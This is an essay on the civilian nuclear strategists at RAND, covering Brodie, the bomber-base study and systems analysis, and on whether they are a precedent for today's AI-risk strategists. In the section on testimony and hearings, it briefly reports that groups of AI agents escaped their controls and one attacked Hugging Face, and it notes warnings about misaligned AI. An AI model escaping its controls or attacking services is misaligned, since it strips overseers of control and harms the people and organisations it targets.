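# The civilians who founded nuclear strategy at RAND, and whether they are a precedent for AI-risk strategists

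## RAND and the civilians who wrote about nuclear war

In the twenty years after 1945, American economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, the idea that a country can prevent an attack by threatening harm that outweighs the attacker's gain. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, funded mainly by the Air Force. The subject seemed to belong to military officers, who flew the bombers, wrote the war plans and had just won a world war. Some people now cite these civilian strategists as a precedent for giving a say in national strategy to researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. How good a precedent they are depends partly on facts that short accounts tend to leave out, such as what the civilians had studied and what they had done during the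 war.

### What the bomb did to military experience

The first full statement of the theory, *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), came from Yale rather than RAND. Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old theorist of naval power there when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he dropped sea power within days to start a book about the new weapon. He edited the book and wrote its two chapters on war and military policy, while Wolfers and other scholars at Yale's Institute of International Studies covered Soviet relations, international organisation and arms control. A draft went to a restricted list of readers in February 1946, and Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had a copy. Brodie did not join RAND's staff until 1951.

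Brodie argued that before the atomic bomb, strategic bombing did cumulative damage over months or years, so a defender could survive some bombs getting through. His example was London, which kept functioning even though some 2,300 German V-1 flying bombs hit it in eighty days. On the defenders' best day, 28 August 1944, they stopped 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England, and four reached London. Four atomic bombs would have destroyed the city. A defence against atomic attack therefore has to stop every bomb, and Brodie saw nothing in the history of air defence, or in the technology then foreseeable, to suggest that anyone could build one.

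Some Army Air Forces officers had tried to play down the atomic bomb by telling the press that two days of ordinary bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but replied that this would have taken 500 or more bombers, and that the same aircraft could physically carry enough atomic bombs to destroy 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same two days.

The bomb also undermined the way the United States was used to winning wars. The country had entered the Second World War with a small peacetime force and expanded it enormously once the fighting began. In *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter, Brodie (1946) argued that a country under atomic attack would lose its cities and factories at the outset and have to fight on with the men already mobilised and the weapons already in store. He complained that military authorities were still planning for slow expansion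 after the outbreak of war. He thought they had on the whole performed brilliantly in the Second World War, but said they would have to be ready to set aside its lessons as possibly irrelevant.

If no defence works and even the victor is ruined, the remaining use for armed forces is to prevent war. In the sentence for which the chapter is remembered, Brodie wrote that the military had so far existed to win wars, but "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." An aggressor who expects to lose his own cities gains little by destroying the other side's cities a few hours earlier. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter him, because a good chance of it, or even his belief that there is a good chance, is enough.

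A threat to retaliate is empty if the enemy's first blow destroys the means of carrying it out. So in 1946 Brodie wanted the retaliatory force spread over many remote reservations, underground where possible, with its own communications and a commander free to act if the national leadership was dead. Later strategists named this kind of retaliation a *second strike*, meaning one delivered by the forces that survive an enemy's attempt to disarm them. They called the disarming attack a *first strike*.

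Brodie was careful not to dismiss military expertise. "No layman can with equanimity differ from the military in their own field," he wrote in *The Absolute Weapon*, and he rejected the fashionable view that officers did not know their business. But he objected that senior officers who predicted that a defence would turn up were arguing from military history, in which most of them were not experts. Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz had said in October 1945 that man had always managed to devise a counter to every new weapon. Brodie, who had written his doctoral thesis on naval inventions and their political effects, called this historically inaccurate. Although he was not a military man, he was a specialist on the point in dispute, and an outsider without that knowledge could not have made the same argument with the same authority.

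Not all officers were complacent. Frederick Dunn, who directed the Yale institute, wrote in the book's introduction that the more perceptive of them were as disturbed as the physicists. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014), some of Brodie's predictions failed, but nobody saw the nuclear future more clearly.

### From operations research to Project RAND

RAND grew out of a different wartime experience, that of *operations research*, in which British and American forces had scientists use data and mathematics to get better results from the equipment at hand. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes a much-told case from the American bombing of Japan, in which civilian scientists proposed stripping the armour from the B-29 bomber to make it lighter and faster. The lighter aircraft outran the Japanese defences and more of them came home, although air force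 doctrine had held that an unprotected bomber would be easy to shoot down.

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, did not want to lose these people when the war ended. In October 1945 he met with Edward Bowles, an MIT researcher who had run an operations research unit, and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company, including Franklin Collbohm, an engineer who had worked on the B-29 campaign. Arnold and General Curtis LeMay found $10 million in unspent war funds. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the resulting Project RAND (for "research and development") to December 1945, and RAND's *Our History* dates it to 1946. By March 1946 it was running as a separate division of Douglas, under an Air Forces contract that promised "independent objective analyses".

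Hounshell (1997) recounts in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* that Douglas's managers came to fear that the apparent conflict of interest in housing RAND would cost them aircraft contracts, and that the researchers disliked working in a company built around products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation made it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave it $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Air Force remained by far its largest customer, which complicates any claim that the strategists were independent.

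Most of the early work was engineering. The first report, in May 1946, was on the design of an artificial satellite, and others covered atomic-powered aircraft and new materials such as titanium. In the first half of 1949 the missiles, electronics and aircraft departments together took 62 per cent of the research budget. Social science had 11 per cent, nuclear physics 9 and economics 6. The people readers now associate with RAND came largely from those last three departments.

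Social scientists came to RAND through an attempt to build a general science of war. Project RAND had a section for the "Evaluation of Military Worth", staffed in part by mathematicians from a wartime government panel that had tried to work out how much each weapon or target contributed to victory. In December 1946 the section's members and consultants argued over how to continue this work. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician, wanted to stay with hard data such as the number of weapons and their physical effects, because each step away from those made the results less reliable. Olaf Helmer, one of RAND's own mathematicians, wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty that took account of human behaviour and context. The group ended up closer to Helmer's position, which allowed it to study what an enemy would do but gave up some of the reliability Wilks wanted to keep.

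Accounts differ on who deserves credit for bringing in social scientists. In the usual story, which Prasad and Schneider tell, John Williams, a mathematician and one of Collbohm's earliest hires, persuaded LeMay to include them. Hounshell found no direct evidence that Williams had insisted on it, and thinks the section probably included social scientists from the start. Williams did organise an invitation-only conference in New York in 1947 that brought in Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch, the sociologist Hans Speier and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. The project had some 200 professionals within about two years of its start, and the average age of the staff in 1950 was under thirty.

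### Systems analysis and the murder boards

RAND's characteristic method was *systems analysis*, which compared whole weapon systems by cost and effect under stated assumptions. Wartime operations researchers usually took the bombers as given and asked how best to fly them. Systems analysts, planning for a kind of war that nobody had fought, asked which combination of bombers, bombs, bases, tankers and defences to buy.

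The first big attempt failed. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician, led a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union that included calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. He assumed a single strike and looked for the most damage per dollar. The study recommended a large fleet of cheap bombers like those used in the Second World War. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, had hoped for a much faster plane and hated the recommendation. The study also ignored how little fissile material the United States had, so the recommended fleet could have run out of bombs.

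RAND staff came to call the underlying trouble the "specification problem". Analysts have to decide what to optimise before they can optimise it, and in a nuclear war the right choice is far from obvious. Damage per dollar was easy to calculate but turned out to be the wrong measure. A second large study, on defending the United States against air attack, fared little better as a general theory, and after it ended in 1951 RAND gave up on broad systems analyses of air warfare. However, James Digby, an analyst and manager at RAND for forty years, credits the air defence study with ideas that prefigured later missiles and radars, in RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996). Both judgments can be right, since a study can produce useful ideas without answering its main question. RAND's big successes came afterwards, on narrower problems such as where to base the bombers of Strategic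 Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that would have carried out a nuclear attack.

A researcher's work had to get past his colleagues first. Staff circulated drafts for comment and received many combative replies. They presented new ideas at sessions they called "murder boards". Carl Builder, another long-serving analyst, wrote in the RAND volume that people with radical ideas often faced attacks first from specialists whose knowledge might lose value, then from managers nervous about their clients, and only then from the Air Force. In his account, the process was partly quality control and partly specialists protecting their own fields, and he gives more credit to stubborn individuals than to the institution.

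In a May 1959 memorandum, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked more than thirty RAND colleagues for criticism and advice, among them physicists, economists, political scientists and engineers, and added that not all of them would agree with everything in it. Few outsiders writing on strategy today have that many critical readers with access to secret data.

According to Hounshell, many of the researchers saw their task as saving the human race, and the more strongly they felt this, the more fiercely they defended their independence.

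### Were they "without military training"?

Of the eight strategists who matter most for what follows, some fit the group's common description as people without military training much better than others.

**Bernard Brodie** earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1940 under the economist Jacob Viner. During World War II he served in the Naval Reserve, at the Bureau of Ordnance and in the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, but he never commanded a ship. He taught at Yale until 1951 and then spent fifteen years on RAND's senior staff.

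**Charles Hitch** was an economist and former Oxford don. He spent part of the Second World War as a corporal, planning how to damage the German economy. He later led RAND's economists and wrote *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* with Roland McKean. Robert McNamara read the book closely just before he became Secretary of Defense in 1961, and hired Hitch as the Pentagon's comptroller.

**Herman Kahn** was a physicist who had served as an enlisted man in the wartime Army. He began in RAND's physics department, where he worked on Monte Carlo methods (estimating an outcome by running a calculation many times with random inputs) and had access to research on what nuclear explosions do to buildings and bodies. That research led him to believe that a country could survive a nuclear war and even, in some sense, win one, which he argued at length in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Most people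 found his studies of post-war recovery distasteful.

**William Kaufmann**, a political scientist with a Yale doctorate, had served in the Army Air Forces. He came to RAND in the 1950s and in 1959 and 1960 developed a forceful briefing on *counterforce*, the strategy of aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces rather than its cities. Counterforce might spare civilians, but it requires weapons that can destroy the enemy's weapons, which a first strike also needs, so the idea was less humane and less safe than it could sound. Kaufmann later advised McNamara.

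**Daniel Ellsberg** is a clear exception to the rule. He studied economics at Harvard, where he was especially interested in how people choose when they do not know the odds. He then served as a Marine Corps officer from 1954 to 1957, leading a rifle platoon and later a company, before joining RAND. He is known mainly for his 1971 leak of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War.

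**Albert Wohlstetter**, who led the study of bomber bases, had trained in mathematical logic at Columbia. He did not serve in uniform. During the war he worked on industrial production, partly for the War Production Board, and he came to RAND in 1951. Prasad and Schneider call him a political scientist, and in 1959 *Life* magazine captioned a photograph of him and his RAND guests as a gathering of economists. He later taught political science at Chicago, which may explain the first label, but he had trained in neither field when he began studying the bomber bases. He is therefore a better example of a true outsider than those labels suggest.

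**Thomas Schelling** was an economist with a Harvard doctorate and no military service. He worked at the Bureau of the Budget, then on the Marshall Plan in Europe, then on foreign aid in the White House, so he had seen governments bargain before he wrote about the subject. His tie to RAND was looser than the others'. He spent a year in residence in 1958–59 and consulted before and after, while employed first by Yale and then by Harvard.

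**John von Neumann**, the mathematician who co-founded game theory, applied for a commission in the Army reserve before the war. He passed the examinations, but the Army rejected him as too old. He then helped design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and sat on the committee that chose Japanese cities as targets. RAND kept him on contract at $200 a month for the thinking he did while shaving. He had no military training, but very few officers understood the atomic bomb as well as he did.

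The phrase "without military training" is therefore literally false of Ellsberg and misleading about Brodie, Hitch, Kahn and Kaufmann, who had all served in the military. It is true of Wohlstetter, Schelling and von Neumann, but all three had worked for the government in war or in foreign policy. A fairer description is that none of the eight had been a career officer or commanded troops in battle, and that nearly all had seen from the inside how a large government works before they advised it.

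Digby, who had been a squadron radar officer, recalled in the RAND volume that most of the early staff knew little about air strategy. Paxson had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and Helmer organised games of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces.

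## AI-risk researchers as strategists, and the argument from precedent

The people compared with RAND's nuclear strategists are a small and mixed group. Most of them first worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and now propose what the United States, or all the major powers together, should do about it. Their main subject is *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. "AI-risk strategists" is a convenient name for them, though it fits some much better than others.

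### Training, employers and money

Leopold Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University in 2021, aged 19, having studied economics and mathematical statistics. He worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed, and then joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman systems. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that superintelligence will decide the military balance and that the American government will eventually take charge of the technology. He had never worked in government or defence. He later founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI, so he profits if investors come to share his forecasts.

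Dan Hendrycks has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Schmidt and Wang did not come to strategy through worry about AI catastrophe. Schmidt is a computer scientist who ran Google for a decade and has his own fortune. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and a commission that Congress set up on AI and national security. Wang, whose parents were physicists at Los Alamos, left MIT to found Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. He moved to Meta in 2025 to lead its AI work.

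*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that follows AI development step by step to superintelligence, came from people closer to the usual picture of outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo studied philosophy in graduate school, then worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped with the writing, introduced the others in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first in RAND's forecasting tournament. Thomas Larsen had run a policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who knew about AI hardware.

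Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with the long-term survival of civilisation, and from one large individual donor. In September 2025 the project reported a $1.44 million grant from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

Dario Amodei is a physicist with a Princeton doctorate who worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement among the companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic depends on investors and customers, and it competes in the race he wants to slow down. South Korea's OhmyNews (2026), in *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%*, argued that the talk of pacing looks more like a way to buy time while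 the companies raise money. It cited a Reuters report that Anthropic lost about $8 billion the previous year, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new products within a couple of weeks of endorsing restraint. OhmyNews is guessing at motives, and a proposal can be sound whatever its author's motives. But the guess is harder to dismiss when someone asks officials to take the proposal on trust.

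Only Schmidt had held an official post in defence, and he is one of the two who fit the label "AI-risk strategist" worst. Nearly all the RAND civilians, however, had worked for the government or served in uniform. RAND's main customer was the Air Force, the organisation it advised, while the AI-risk strategists are funded by private donations or by the industry whose products they warn about.

### What access they have had

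*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which Marine Corps University published, says that until recently strategists and foreign policy experts could laugh at AI futurists and dismiss them. That had begun to change by 2025. *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors to its website, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it. By September, its authors had also run about 35 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how governments and companies might respond as AI advances.

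On 23 September 2026 Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, the other speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted beforehand that Amodei and Altman had called for slower development. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing whether people could misuse a model or lose control of it.

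The results were less impressive than the audience. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

A week after the Security Council meeting, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for much more openness from the companies, after groups of AI agents had escaped their controls and one group had attacked Hugging Face. He also asked for the companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes into AI research from around half to about 10 per cent. Neither request rests on a theory of deterrence or on any special knowledge of foreign policy. He was speaking about an industry he had worked in, to a subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District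 of Columbia and the census.

On 5 October he appeared before the New York City Council with Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reported that Turner did make a claim about national strategy. He said that the United States could be building its own adversary, and that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might become a greater threat than China's AI ambitions.

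The defence press and the larger Washington think tanks were also paying attention by the end of the year. In November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article in the trade publication Defense One, that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The Center for American Progress called for a joint committee of Congress on the danger of automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

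### The argument in four premises

People who cite RAND on behalf of these researchers usually do it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Military officers had no relevant experience of the atomic bomb, so their expertise counted for less than usual.
2. Civilians with technical and analytic training produced better strategy than the officers did.
3. Advanced AI is a similar case, in which a new technology makes much existing experience irrelevant.
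4. AI-risk researchers resemble those civilians in the respects that made them good strategists.

The conclusion is that decision-makers should give AI-risk researchers a say in *grand strategy*, the way a state combines military, economic and diplomatic means to secure its main aims.

The claim about the officers is the easiest to defend, and Brodie had already argued for it in 1946. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, agrees that nuclear weapons abruptly forced strategists to rethink many of their core assumptions. But this lowers the value of the officers' opinion without raising the value of anyone else's.

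Whether the civilians' strategy was better is much harder to settle, because it requires a comparison with what the officers would have done without them. People often point to the civilians' influence instead, but bad advice can shape decisions too. So even if *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, is right that the work of Schelling and his colleagues helped shape key decisions of the American government, that doesn't show their strategy was better.

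AI resembles the bomb in that it could quickly upset the military balance and nobody has fought a war with superintelligence. But by 1946 the bomb had destroyed two cities, so Brodie could reason from known effects. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so strategists have to forecast its effects. Aschenbrenner thinks it could cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treated this as a serious but uncertain possibility, partly because nuclear weapons are crude by modern standards and might be hard for an AI to interfere with.

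Officers also know more about AI than their predecessors knew about the bomb in 1945. More than 20,000 people across 35 American military organisations were using the Pentagon's Maven targeting system by May 2025. The armed forces therefore have some experience with AI to build on, though none with superintelligence.

The resemblance between the people is the weakest part of the argument as its supporters usually present it, though some of the likenesses are real. Both groups were young and technically trained, and many in both believed they were helping to save humanity. American Heritage describes RAND's nuclear thinkers at the height of the Cold War as isolated from the rest of the world, with a strong sense of mission and an air of self-confidence. That description, which is only partly flattering, would also fit many people in San Francisco today.

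AI-risk strategists mostly lack government experience, secret data and anything like RAND's murder boards. Their science is also younger. The physics of nuclear explosions was well understood by the 1950s, whereas Kokotajlo told the Senate that the study of how to align AI systems is "more like psychology than engineering". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that Cold War nuclear researchers devised the first formal frameworks for analysing the risks of powerful technologies, and that evaluators still hold defence systems to the resulting standards. It argues that the risk thresholds used in AI safety are weaker and could compromise national security. If so, the AI-risk community is worse than the nuclear researchers at analysing risk, the skill it claims to share with them.

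### Heard, deferred to, or in charge

Having "a say" can mean three different things. Someone has standing *to be heard* if officials will read the argument and judge it on its merits, as Eisenhower could with a draft of *The Absolute Weapon*. Someone has standing *to be deferred to* if officials will follow the advice because of who is giving it, when they can't check the reasoning themselves. And someone has standing *to decide* if the choice is theirs. Hitch came close to this when he took over the Pentagon's budget, but McNamara had appointed him, and McNamara answered to a president.

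The RAND precedent justifies giving AI-risk researchers a hearing if the civilian strategists sometimes noticed important things that officers had missed. Deferring to the researchers would require a stronger precedent, in which the civilians were usually right and officials at the time could have told which of them to trust.

That last condition is a problem today because the people asking for trust disagree, so an official who wanted to defer to the AI experts would still have to choose among them. In May 2026 Anthropic urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that Bengio told the Security Council in September that governments shouldn't accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because their own choices had created it. Delangue told the same meeting that stories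 based on fear were a bad guide to decisions about AI.

Amodei is an awkward case because he already makes some strategically important decisions. In 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and chose which organisations could use it, giving access to more than fifty. He has this power because he runs the company, not because of any historical precedent. Altman, who has the same kind of power, told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

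### Who holds which view

The view that the history *supports* the outsiders is mostly implied. The journalist Robert Wright comes close to it in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (2026). He says that the atomic age produced much creative thinking about security, and that the American foreign policy establishment is now doing roughly the opposite with AI. His evidence includes a podcast on which two former Biden administration officials discussed Mythos at length without mentioning the possibility of an international agreement. He thinks the early nuclear strategists would have considered it, since they knew from game theory that rivals can both lose. Two officials on one podcast are a small sample to compare with the best minds of the 1950s. Wright's complaint is also about the professionals, so it leaves open who should replace or correct them.

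Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imply something similar by modelling MAIM, including its name, on nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner does draw a historical parallel for the few hundred people he thinks see what is coming, but he compares them to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, physicists who helped develop the bomb. Their record as strategists is separate from RAND's.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, sees the history as a reason to be wary of such outsiders. In a 2022 essay, he used the nuclear scientists and strategists as a cautionary tale for people who believe they are in an AI race.

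Others think that the popular story misdescribes the history. The historian Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the civilian strategists mostly gave officials respectable reasons for policies they would have followed anyway. He was writing about the Cold War and Vietnam, so applying his argument to AI is an inference. If RAND's thinkers never had much influence, nobody can cite their influence as a model. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the warning, because a critic can't easily say that the strategists hardly mattered and also blame them for disasters.

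### Ferguson's call for a new Kissinger

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution and Henry Kissinger's biographer, wants a different kind of outsider. His working paper of 2 June, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), begins with Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). Kissinger argued that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because carrying it out was so dangerous, and that the United States therefore needed the option of a limited one. Ferguson says that although the academic theorists never accepted this, limited nuclear war became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe. "Six decades later," he writes, "we desperately need someone of Kissinger's intellectual breadth and depth" to do the same for AI.

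Kissinger was a civilian too, but his training was in history and government, and his doctoral thesis was about the statesmen who rebuilt Europe after Napoleon. Ferguson admires the ability to absorb a new technology and see what it will do to politics. On this model, the strategist learns from technical people and works with them, but is not one of them. Kissinger worked that way at the end of his life, when he wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with two computer scientists, one of whom was Schmidt.

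Ferguson's recommendations are close to what many AI-risk strategists want, although he places people who would halt AI development for fear of extinction at an extreme of the debate. He proposes a binding agreement among American companies to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public, and an arms control agreement between the United States and China. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears that China might move against Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, before the American lead becomes decisive.

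Kissinger alone is a weak precedent. He backed away from his own theory of limited nuclear war within a few years of publishing it, so NATO's adoption of something like it doesn't show that he was right. He also ended up with far more power than anyone at RAND, first as national security adviser and then as Secretary of State, and historians still argue bitterly over how he used it. Someone like Kissinger is also hard to identify in advance. Officials can look for people trained in economics or physics, but "breadth and depth" is a quality that people tend to recognize only in hindsight.

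## The case for outsiders: the study of vulnerable bomber bases

The best evidence that RAND's civilians could improve on military planning is a study of where Strategic Air Command should base its bombers. It followed Paxson's failed bombing study, whose measure, damage per dollar, did not account for whether the bombers would survive until they were ordered to attack.

Wohlstetter, still a consultant at RAND when the work began, led the base study with Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen. Their report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared basing systems by the cost of destroying a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets. They warned that this measure was less straightforward than it looked, because SAC might have to hit Soviet airfields first, slow an invasion of Western Europe, or fight another war like the one in Korea. A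 force that is good at winning a war also isn't necessarily the best one for deterring it. So they ran the comparison with a fixed task, with a fixed budget, and with wrong guesses about Soviet strength, and found that the same system kept winning in the campaigns they compared.

### Changing the question

The work began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff in Washington, according to RAND's follow-up report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). In the usual account, the Air Staff wanted to know how best to acquire, build and maintain bases abroad. RAND's analysts instead asked which overall system of bases, bombers, tankers and defences would do the most damage while Soviet bombers were attacking the Strategic Air Command (SAC).

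It is a little uncertain how much credit they deserve for the switch. In 1956, RAND described the entire project as a study of the strike force under atomic attack, begun at the Air Staff's request. Either some officers were already worried about vulnerability in 1951, or RAND was describing the assignment in light of what it had since found.

The analysis depended on four distances from a base: to the targets, to the best entry points into Soviet air defences, to supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers would come. A base near the Soviet Union saves fuel and lets bombers fly more often, but it is easier for Soviet aircraft to reach. Officers had good reasons to like forward bases. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) considered the possibility that a force overseas could mount more than two and a half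 times as many strikes as the same force flying from home.

The study began with the Air Force's plan for 1956. The planned force included about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, counting reconnaissance versions, some 300 older B-36s and roughly one wing of new B-52s. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. Most of the force would stay in the United States in peacetime. Once war broke out, nearly all the combat-ready B-47 wings would move overseas and fight from a network of about 82 bases.

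Every overseas base from which the bombers were to operate was within range of Soviet medium bombers, and a third were also within range of light bombers. About five-sixths of the bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor.

Wohlstetter and colleagues compared this plan with four others:

- **Strengthened overseas bases.** The B-47s still move abroad in wartime, but with better shelters, more radar and stronger air defences.
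- **Intermediate bases.** They operate from places farther back, such as Labrador and Newfoundland.
- **Refuelling in the air.** They stay at home bases and reach their targets with the help of tanker aircraft.
- **Refuelling on the ground.** They stay at home bases and land briefly overseas for fuel on the way to the target, on the way back, or both.

All four plans used the same bombers and kept them in the United States in peacetime. The authors also gave each plan the routes and tactics that suited it best, and let the Soviet side adapt to each plan.

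### What an attack would do

The study's most alarming estimate was that a single Soviet mass raid with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of SAC's medium bombers at their bases in the United States. With enough warning to get the aircraft away, the loss would fall below 20 per cent. SAC already had an evacuation plan, but many of its home bases were so near the edge of the planned radar network that there would not be time to carry it out.

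Overseas bases usually had no time to evacuate. A few bombs per base would destroy most of the aircraft that had survived the attack on the United States and then moved abroad. The authors calculated that a 40-kiloton bomb, aimed accurately enough for half of all bombs to land within 4,000 feet of the target point, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft, buildings, supplies and people exposed on most bases.

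The main Soviet bomber expected in 1956, the Tu-4, could reach the American bases on a one-way mission but couldn't return without refuelling. Wohlstetter and his colleagues conceded in 1954 that they had no reliable knowledge of what Soviet forces would be like by 1956, so they repeated the calculation for a weak, a moderate and a strong Soviet attack. People later disputed whether Wohlstetter had exaggerated the danger, as part of the argument over missiles.

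The table gives the three-year cost, in billions of dollars, of destroying the same Soviet industrial targets under three of the plans.

| How the B-47s operate | 30 Soviet bombs aimed at SAC | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From home, refuelling on the ground overseas | 22.4 | 26.4 | 34.3 |
| From home, refuelling in the air | 40.1 | 45.9 | 63.7 |
| From strengthened overseas bases | 32.5 | 47.1 | 64.4 |

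Overseas bases look tolerable against 30 bombs but not against 120, because the Air Force would have to buy so many more spare bombers to replace those lost on the ground. With strengthened overseas bases, it would need 580 spares against 30 bombs, 1,500 against 120 and 3,020 against 240. The last figure also assumes that the Soviet Union strikes twice for every strike from the overseas bases. With ground refuelling, the Air Force would need 40, 395 and 913 spares.

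Refuelling in the air avoids most of these losses but needs an enormous tanker fleet. A B-47 force that used tankers to attack targets 5,200 nautical miles away would cost ten times as much as one attacking targets within the bomber's unrefuelled range. A ground refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of keeping a bomber wing in the United States.

Surprisingly, the intermediate bases, a compromise between safety and closeness to the targets, did worst. Operating from Labrador and Newfoundland cost $54.6 billion against the weak attack and $77.7 billion against the moderate one. The bombers were still outside the deep American radar network, so they couldn't count on escaping, and they were so far from their targets that they needed tankers.

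The gaps were wider when the budget was fixed at $40 billion and the comparison was by targets destroyed. Against the moderate attack, bombers refuelled on the ground destroyed 501 targets, those based overseas 165 and those refuelled in the air 88. If Soviet forces were stronger than the planners had expected, the totals fell to 265, 67 and 13. Air defences can shoot at only so many aircraft at once, so a larger share of bombers gets through when more arrive together. Money spent on tankers, or on bombers destroyed on the runway, does not increase the number that arrive.

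### The recommendation

Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, well inside the radar network, and using overseas bases mainly for refueling. A bomber would spend no more than two or three hours on the ground at a base near Soviet territory. SAC would have many more of these bases than it needed and would use them irregularly, so that any one base would probably be empty if the Soviets attacked it. SAC would also store fuel underground and train crews to repair damaged runways.

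The study's plan could not work without overseas bases, although it is often remembered as advice to bring the bombers home and spread them out, which is how Prasad and Schneider summarise it. Wohlstetter later called overseas bases indispensable in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, a reply to a General Smith. The study also treated dispersal as a poor substitute for evacuation, since aircraft that had already left would be safe however many bombs hit the base. If SAC doubled the number of its bases, the Soviet Union could double the number of its bombs, and if SAC parked its aircraft farther apart on each base, the Soviet Union could use bigger bombs. The study favoured defences that would still work if the enemy had been underestimated.

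The authors considered whether SAC could make forward bases safe by destroying the Soviet bombers early in the war, and thought it unlikely. Soviet bombers could evacuate too and use spare airfields, and the United States didn't know where all of those were. Shorter-range Soviet aircraft could reach many of the forward bases, so the Americans would have to destroy nearly the whole Soviet air force before moving in. By then SAC would have finished most of its attack on industry. The authors accepted that forward bases had advantages for hitting an advancing army and for any war fought with conventional bombs.

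### From a bomber study to a theory of deterrence

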